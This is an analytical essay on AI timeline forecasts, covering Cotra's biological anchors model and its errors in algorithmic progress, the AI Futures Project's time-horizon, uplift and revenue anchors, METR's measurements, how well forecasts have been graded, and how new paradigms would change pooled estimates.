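*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the output as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these are the chances that somebody could afford to train it by then. After considering other evidence, Cotra put her own median at 2050, then moved it to 2040 in 2022.

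### What averaging the anchors could absorb

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait for each anchor is

orders of magnitude still to cross / orders of magnitude gained per year

The table starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and applies two growth rates. Alexander later attributed the first, 3.6 times a year, to Cotra's forecast. The second, 10.7 times a year, is his figure for actual growth.

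| Anchor | Orders of magnitude to cross | Years at 3.6× a year | Years at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 10.5 | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 18 | 32 | 17 |
| Weighted average | 11.6 | 21 | 11 |

At a constant growth rate of 3.6 times a year, the weighted average falls in 2041, about a decade before the model's median. The model's median is later partly because growth slows in Cotra's model. The values Hadshar lists imply growth of only 2.1 to 2.5 times a year after 2025, and less once spending levels off. The 10% chance that none of the anchors is enough also pushes the median later. Constant rates are still good enough for comparing the effects of different mistakes.

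A large mistake in one anchor has little effect on the average. Alexander's later article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹. This error would delay that anchor by about seven years at the slower growth rate. Because the anchor has only a ninth of the six anchors' combined weight, the average would move by 0.8 years.

Mistakes at the two ends also offset each other. On a logarithmic scale, the weighted average of the six medians is about 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, almost the same as the medium-horizon anchor alone. Alexander observes that using only that anchor would barely change the model's estimates. But the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, or 13 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, so he goes too far when he suggests that the choice of horizon makes little difference with twelve orders to cross. The choice made little difference to the result only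 because Cotra gave weight to both sides.

Averaging would do less to offset a mistake about the brain. If the brain performs ten times as many FLOP as Cotra thought, the genome and lifetime anchors rise by about one order of magnitude. The three brain-sized networks rise by about two, because a larger model also needs more examples. Only the evolution anchor stays the same. The weighted average rises by 1.6 orders of magnitude, which delays the forecast date by about three years.

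A mistake in the growth rate is even worse, because it changes every wait in the table by the same proportion. Raising the rate from 3.6 to 10.7 times a year shortens each wait by 46%. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, a round figure for the distance, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Moving one anchor by one order of magnitude shifts only that anchor's date, by less than two years. Reweighting the anchors wouldn't have been a good remedy either, because at 3.6 times a year only the lifetime anchor comes within reach by 2030, and Cotra had sound reasons for giving it a weight of just 5%.

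### Later forecasts from the same model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revision that allowed AI to speed up its own development. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which more effective compute makes AI more capable, so it can automate more tasks. That automation attracts investment and speeds up research on hardware and algorithms, which increases effective compute. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's summaries, reports that Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

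Adding the feedback improved the model and moved the median from about 2053 to 2043. But Davidson kept growth rates close to Cotra's for the years before the feedback takes effect, so averaging the two medians to get 2048 would not have corrected any mistake in those rates.

Hadshar's study came closer to an independent check. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which 31 or 32 superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records) had answered questions about spending, prices and algorithms.

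| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters' figures moved the median to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly. By 2023, a training run had already exceeded their figure for the largest run by 2024. They also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and their forecast turned out to be closer. That comparison is rough, because their question concerned a narrow image-recognition task and covered only 2024 to 2030.

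The superforecasters' rates for spending, prices and algorithms together imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.0 a year, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for Cotra's rates. The two sets of forecasts disagreed about every input, but both totals were far below the rate since measured, so averaging them could not have cancelled the error. Combining Cotra's rates for spending and prices with the superforecasters' rate for algorithms would have worked slightly better, giving a factor of about 2.7 a year.

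The superforecasters did not accept Cotra's model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%.

### How the trends turned out

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. His figures come from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, who compared its inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' latest plans. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson expected. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas.

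The largest error was in algorithmic progress. The forecasts had algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year, but in Epoch's data the gain was about 200% a year, which means efficiency tripled annually. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and hardware prices but had ignored the trend towards longer training runs.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a goal that nobody has reached. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Alexander explains that progress looks much slower on an easy task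 such as matching AlexNet than at the frontier, because researchers have already found the obvious improvements for the easy task.

His figures make it possible to separate the errors. The forecasts' growth of 3.6 times a year includes algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year, which implies that computation itself grew 2.8 times a year.

| Assumptions | Algorithms | Computation | Effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders |
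|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.3× | 2.8× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 1.7× | 2.8× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Measured algorithmic progress | 3.0× | 2.8× | 8.3× | 13 |
| All measured rates | 3.0× | 3.6× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress removes nearly nine of the ten years. About four of those years come from Cotra's downward adjustment, and the rest come from using a source that measured progress on an easy task.

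Other estimates of algorithmic progress support the correction. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year by a different method, comparing training computation with the length of task that models can complete. A 2022 Epoch estimate, which Hadshar cites, is that the requirement halves every nine months, or falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. If computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, any rate between 2.5 and 3.5 gives a crossing time of 11 to 13 years, so the exact rate matters little.

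Two earlier critics came close to finding the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was essentially an assumption that Moore's Law, the long decline in the cost of computing, would continue, and added almost as an aside that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks the main argument was wrong but the aside was right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

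Hobbhahn also pointed out that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and the decline in prices, which made the model overconfident. The final distribution looked cautious because the anchors' medians covered thirteen orders of magnitude, but that width reflected uncertainty about how much computation was needed and almost none about how fast developers would reach that amount. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions and let readers change the inputs, but her best guess gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, the median year in the rerun.

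### Moravec and the objection from other approaches

Yudkowsky set out his criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from 2021. It begins with a forecast from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec studied the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Extending the trend in computing power, he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and he predicted strong AI for about the same time. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive as predicted.

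In Yudkowsky's view, when transformative AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only available computing power. Yudkowsky argued that Cotra had the same problem in a more elaborate form, because her parameter counts and horizon lengths described one way of building AI, and the first approach to succeed might have no such quantities.

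If AGI arrived around 2040, he expected it to come by a route nobody yet knew, which would make the calculation irrelevant. If it arrived around 2025, he thought it might come by a known route, but then the calculation would have been wrong anyway.

Moravec's forecast is a poor precedent for Yudkowsky's argument that leaving out rival approaches makes a forecast too late, because Moravec's date was too early. He had left out part of what his own approach required, including the computation for training, which Cotra set out to estimate. His forecast better supports another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that enough computing power does not guarantee a working AI. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

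Yudkowsky also found the date suspicious. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, which fits a half-joking rule, credited to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead.

### A soft upper bound

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that most of this criticism attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. He quotes a section of her report about transformative AI arriving by a different path, where she argued that once training a very large model becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly take that route or a cheaper one. She expected her model's probabilities to be too high for dates a few years away, when data or testing might hold up progress, and too low for dates such as 2075, by which time somebody would probably have found another path. Karnofsky therefore reads the forecast as a soft upper bound, as he also argues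 in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Karnofsky conceded that the exact GPT design would probably not be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new approach would take over by 2040, since deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. In response to Platt's rule, he said that his own median was forty years away and that he knew people who had used the same report to arrive at fifteen years or less.

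Karnofsky's defence of Moravec is less convincing. He called the 1988 forecast impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere in sight, because he himself expected transformative AI around 2060 and Yudkowsky apparently expected it sooner. But he was judging one forecast by two others, which does not show that Moravec's reasoning was sound.

The reply does show that Cotra had considered other approaches. Her forecast provides an 80% upper bound only around the end of the century. The probability is about 78% by 2100, and it can never exceed 90% because the forecast assigns 10% to "none of these". People usually quote the median date, and Cotra herself suggested treating the output as a rough central estimate because she thought the model had errors in both directions.

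Underestimating growth makes the forecast later than necessary as an upper bound, but not false. The error therefore mattered little to someone who used the forecast only to conclude that transformative AI would probably arrive this century, but someone who planned around 2052 may have been off by about twenty years.

### Shared parameter or omitted approach?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was largely right, but that one poorly estimated parameter, compounded by smaller errors in the same direction, made its forecast date badly wrong. As of early 2026, he sees no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected. Progress has mostly come from more computation and steadily improving algorithms. But he credits Yudkowsky with correctly concluding that AI would come sooner than 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better.

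The arithmetic favours Alexander's explanation of the gap between the two dates. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance by 2030. For an omitted approach alone to raise that to 50%, its own chance of success by 2030 would have to be u, where

1 − 0.92 × (1 − u) = 0.5

This gives u = 46%, a very large reserve for an approach that nobody could describe in 2020. Correcting the growth rates, which are measured, moves the median about as far.

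However, the distinction between a better parameter and a new approach depends partly on how advances are classified, because any new technique that saves computation appears as faster growth in effective compute. The reasoning models of 2024, which do much of their computation while answering instead of during training, are a borderline case. Alexander acknowledges a break in the trend at that point, but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm and notes that Cotra was not measuring it. Someone who classified reasoning models as a new approach would attribute more of the forecast's error to the omission of rival approaches.

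Alexander also rejects the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours, according to the measurement organization METR. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can complete with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed per training example. Cotra expected some skills learned over short horizons to carry over to longer tasks, so success on long tasks does not show that training needs long examples.

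A more serious difficulty is that AGI has not arrived, as Alexander says, so nobody knows whether the forecast was too early or too late, let alone by how much. The 2030 figure comes from a corrected model. Alexander supports it by pointing out that it matches current opinion, but many of the people who hold that opinion have seen the same data on computation. The 2030 date is also for AGI, while Cotra forecast transformative AI. The superforecasters in Hadshar's study gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, more than three times their figure for AI that transforms the economy.

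Growth also may not continue at the measured rate. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2025 and 3.6 a year after that, it would reach the end of the twelve orders of magnitude in about 2037.

The measurements show that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, but they provide much less evidence about how much computation transformative AI requires. The measured growth rate implies a date of about 2035 if the long-horizon anchor is right, but it can't be used to estimate a date if none of the anchors is right. Moravec's forecast of computing power was off by only about two years, yet it did not enable him to predict when AI would arrive.

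## How independent today's AI timeline methods are

Cotra turned to biology in 2020 because nobody could measure how close AI systems were to doing a researcher's job. Forecasters now have several rough measurements, including the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers and how much revenue it brings in. Forecasts based on these measurements look more varied than her six anchors, but much of their data comes from two organizations, METR and the AI company Anthropic.

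### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was both easy enough for early language models and hard enough for those of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours, and used human working time as the common scale.

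The trend gives a date only after someone chooses a target. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Going from 27 minutes to a year of work (about 2,000 hours) takes 12 doublings. The table uses the model's release in November 2025 as its starting point.

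| Doubling time | Target of one year's work | Target of three years' work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | December 2029 | June 2030 |
| 5.5 months | June 2031 | March 2032 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, changed both choices in April 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his target at the 80% success rate from three years to one. His median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His dates are earlier than those in the table partly because the trend can steepen in his model.

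The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecast behind it used two models. One extrapolated the time horizon. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of the RE-Bench benchmark, then added time for each gap between passing the test and doing an engineer's job, such as handling longer projects. METR also created RE-Bench, so both models started from METR's measurements. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own forecast, with later dates. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters acknowledges that they too had relied heavily on the time horizon.

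### Three anchors in one model

By August 2026 the group had added two ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder requires, as alternatives to using time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A factor of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

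months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. That date depends heavily on the present uplift, for which the evidence is poor.

| Present uplift | Where the number comes from | Automated coder |
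|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's experiment | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High estimate from METR's experiment | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic employees' own estimates | September 2027 |

METR (2026) compared how long open-source developers took on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made them 19% slower. In the later round, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR believes the true speed-up is larger, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. It also warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

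Kwa, a METR researcher, instead tried to infer uplift from output (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had reported merging eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculated that this more than doubles a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

The third anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they expect a company with an automated coder to earn.

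All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo wrote that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident. Some extra confidence was reasonable, because surveys of programmers and company accounts can be wrong for different reasons. But each anchor estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and Kokotajlo used the same projection of effective compute to convert each estimate into a date. His overall median was November 2027, 15 months away. If effective compute grew half as fast as projected, the wait would roughly double and the median would move to early 2029, whichever anchor he used.

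The same people also chose inputs for more than one method. Kokotajlo chose them for all three of his anchors, and set his doubling time for uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The AI Futures Project says the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, apart from Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's results. They accept that they may still have favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

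Each forecaster pooled the three anchors' distributions, giving uplift the most weight, and then adjusted the result by hand. Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. These adjustments address errors common to all three anchors, which reweighting could not correct.

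### Which inputs the methods share

The table compares these methods with expert panels and forecasting platforms. "Implied" means the input helped produce the past trend, so extending the trend assumes the input will continue.

| Method | METR's task suite | Continued growth in compute | Present machine learning is enough | No deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon trend | Yes | Implied | Implied | Implied |
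| Benchmark model, April 2025 | Yes | Implied | Implied | Varies by forecaster |
| Time-horizon anchor, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uplift anchor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue anchor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert panels | Some members | Some members | Some members | No |
| Forecasting platforms | Some members | Some members | Some members | No |

The first column is the only one that doesn't apply to the uplift and revenue anchors. Panelists and forecasters on platforms can use any evidence, and their forecasts should allow for a slowdown if they think one is likely. But we can't tell from their median forecast how many of them used METR's chart.

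Nobody can calculate the correlation between these methods' errors before the forecast event happens, but past revisions serve as a rough input-change test. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their median timelines by about a year and a half, citing METR's faster trend and the impressive performance of new coding agents. They revised their medians again in November, and the largest single reason was another METR publication.

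According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with six ways of forecasting when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

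| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

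Most of the six methods depend on how Anthropic's research has gone recently, so their agreement to within a year and a half is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or its employees overestimate their productivity, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

The forecasters converted METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is close to 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range. In August even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. But 1.2 would have surprised hardly anyone. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Most of the shift in the forecasts therefore depends on using the middle of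 METR's wide range.

Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Zvi points out that the released models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the acceleration is clear only with unreleased models included.

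Earlier in 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent acceleration might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not last. METR, which had access to the company's data, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

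### When a shared input weakens

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A year of work is seven doublings beyond 16 hours, which would take 28 months at one doubling every four months. Until METR has longer tasks, its chart can't reliably show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down in that range. Forecasts that use the time horizon would still produce a date, but forecasters would no longer be able to correct it using results from new models.

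With the more careful measurement at its limit, the natural response is to give more weight to uplift, as the AI Futures Project did in August. Measurements of uplift have no such limit but are much less careful. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR called such answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

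A deliberate slowdown would affect a different set of forecasts. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its written materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed none. Some companies did slow down that year. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September.

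A short pause hardly changes a forecast, but the possibility of a long one does. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and 15% if companies or governments impose a long slowdown. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.395

or about 40%. The same correction applies to all three anchors, so their agreement offers no protection against a pause. It should not apply to a platform's forecast that already allows for one.

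### Medians for different events

The published medians run from 2027 to 2050, and much of that range comes from differences in what the forecasters mean.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Fastest feasible progress |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | Fastest feasible progress |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | Fastest feasible progress |
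| FutureSearch, April 2026 | Superhuman coder | 2031 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

"Weakly general AI" on Metaculus means one system that passes a short list of tests, and it need not be able to replace any worker. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much stricter definition of AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Averaging Kokotajlo's date with the dates for weakly general AI and the institute's AGI gives about 2035, but that average is not a forecast of any of the three milestones.

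The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so its probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. An expert could hold that view and still agree with Kokotajlo about coding, because an AI can take over programming long before it outperforms good lawyers, teachers and managers.

The forecasters disagree even when the definitions match. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding as the institute's definition. In November its forecasters gave that a 35–65% chance before 2028. A possible slowdown might explain a few years of the difference, and some may be due to timing, since the institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR reported on Anthropic. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects different beliefs about how quickly coding ability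 will lead to other cognitive abilities. Averaging the two forecasts would hide this disagreement, which is the most useful thing to learn from them.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
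|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two forecasts were clearly too low, while the software forecast was too high. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value, since revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

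The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose. The forecasts' mean squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

Most respondents had come through AI Digest's own newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines that outperform workers at every task by 2030. They were about as accurate as the rest, which suggests that short timelines don't make people better forecasters. Epoch AI suggests an explanation, which is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean for real work, as Lifland and the more sceptical Ege Erdil do. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore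 gives little reason to prefer one arrival date for such machines over another.

The AI 2027 scenario is easier to grade than most because it contains dated numbers. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. The February figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%, because nearly half of them were about computing power, which had grown almost on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories for the same reason that an analyst averages near-duplicate forecasts before combining them with others.

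Critics thought even 65% was too high. Second Thoughts noted that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the better scores came largely from benchmarks and data-centre construction. Revenue was at 80%, and a reply to the criticism says it later exceeded the prediction. By November, Lifland and his colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgments may be reasonable given the data at the time, but they rest on different and shaky measures of how much AI helps.

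Kokotajlo uses the grading as a further forecasting method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. He was struck by how close this date was to his three anchors. But the grades include revenue and uplift, so the method shares data with two of those anchors.

### Revisions in both directions

The forecasters' medians have moved later and then earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
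|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 (automated coder) | Early 2032 (automated coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (automated coder) | Mid-2030 (automated coder) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (automated coder) | January 2030 (automated coder) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |

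Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that, even at publication, the scenario was faster than its writers' median forecasts, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. When the forecast dates moved later at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. Four months later, the medians were moving earlier again. FutureSearch's forecast changed much less, from 2032 to 2031.

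A good forecast can move in both directions over time, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. The size of the latest move is more worrying. In August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027. Three months later he thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. One METR report should not often move a distribution that far if the distribution properly allowed for what METR might find.

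The episode also shows how hard it is to learn from forecasts that have not yet resolved. The April 2025 model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland had chosen 2030 instead, to allow for unknown problems, and in August he was glad he had. By November, the model's earlier date looked closer to correct again.

### If the technology changes course

Developers of language models have already changed their approach once during the period that METR's chart covers, when they released the first reasoning models in 2024. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, links these models to a drop in the time horizon's doubling time from about seven months to about three and a half. The main evidence for that link is timing. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had raised the possibility of a faster trend when it had only six data points, and that its 2026 update supported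 the faster trend.

A forecaster who extended the seven-month doubling trend for two years from early 2024 would have predicted an 11-fold increase in the time horizon. Doubling every four months gives a 64-fold increase. The error would have come from a new technique that the earlier trend could not reveal. As with the long record of shrinking chip features, extending today's faster trend assumes that reasoning models will keep improving at this rate or that something else will take over.

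Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would need another trend-breaking breakthrough. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress has since accelerated mainly because AI is helping with the research, without an obvious replacement for language models. A forecaster who watched only for rival approaches would have missed this acceleration.

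Other researchers expect language models to fall short of human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks they are not a viable path to it, but that another form of deep learning might be. If he is right, every method marked "yes" or "implied" in the third column of the table of shared inputs relies on the same false assumption. Pooling the time-horizon, uplift and revenue anchors would not correct the error, because all three measure the progress of language models.

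Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new approach need not mean a long wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If the present approach is a years old, the chance that a comparable advance arrives within t years is

t / (t + a)

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, so a = 9. The chance of another advance as large is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

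This rule is a useful correction for anyone who concludes from "language models are not enough" that AGI is decades away. But it estimates the date of a single invention, and AGI may need several. It also leaves out the time between an invention and its results, which was five years from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time, since companies already have the computers to scale up a promising idea. He also regards the rule as conservative, because far more researchers are now looking for such ideas.

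Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn, expects a different approach to AI to arrive abruptly. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers have yet to discover, and that a small group could suddenly find it. The algorithm might need very little computing power. He accepts that technologies that could be enormously profitable rarely advance so suddenly. If he is right, METR's tasks and company revenue would provide little warning, and a pause in the largest training runs might not delay the discovery.

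These views change a pooled forecast in different ways. Suppose that, if language models are enough to reach AGI, the trend-based methods give it a 70% chance of arriving by early 2030, about three years away, and a 90% chance by early 2035, about eight years away. The table adds two invented figures, a 40% chance that language models are not enough and a 2% chance each year that a separate approach abruptly succeeds.

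| Assumption | By early 2030 | By early 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are certain to be enough | 70% | 90% |
| 40% chance that they are not, and nothing replaces them | 42% | 54% |
| 40% chance that they are not, with a replacement by Alexander's formula | 52% | 73% |
| Certain to be enough, plus an abrupt rival | 72% | 91% |
| 40% chance that they are not, plus an abrupt rival | 45% | 61% |

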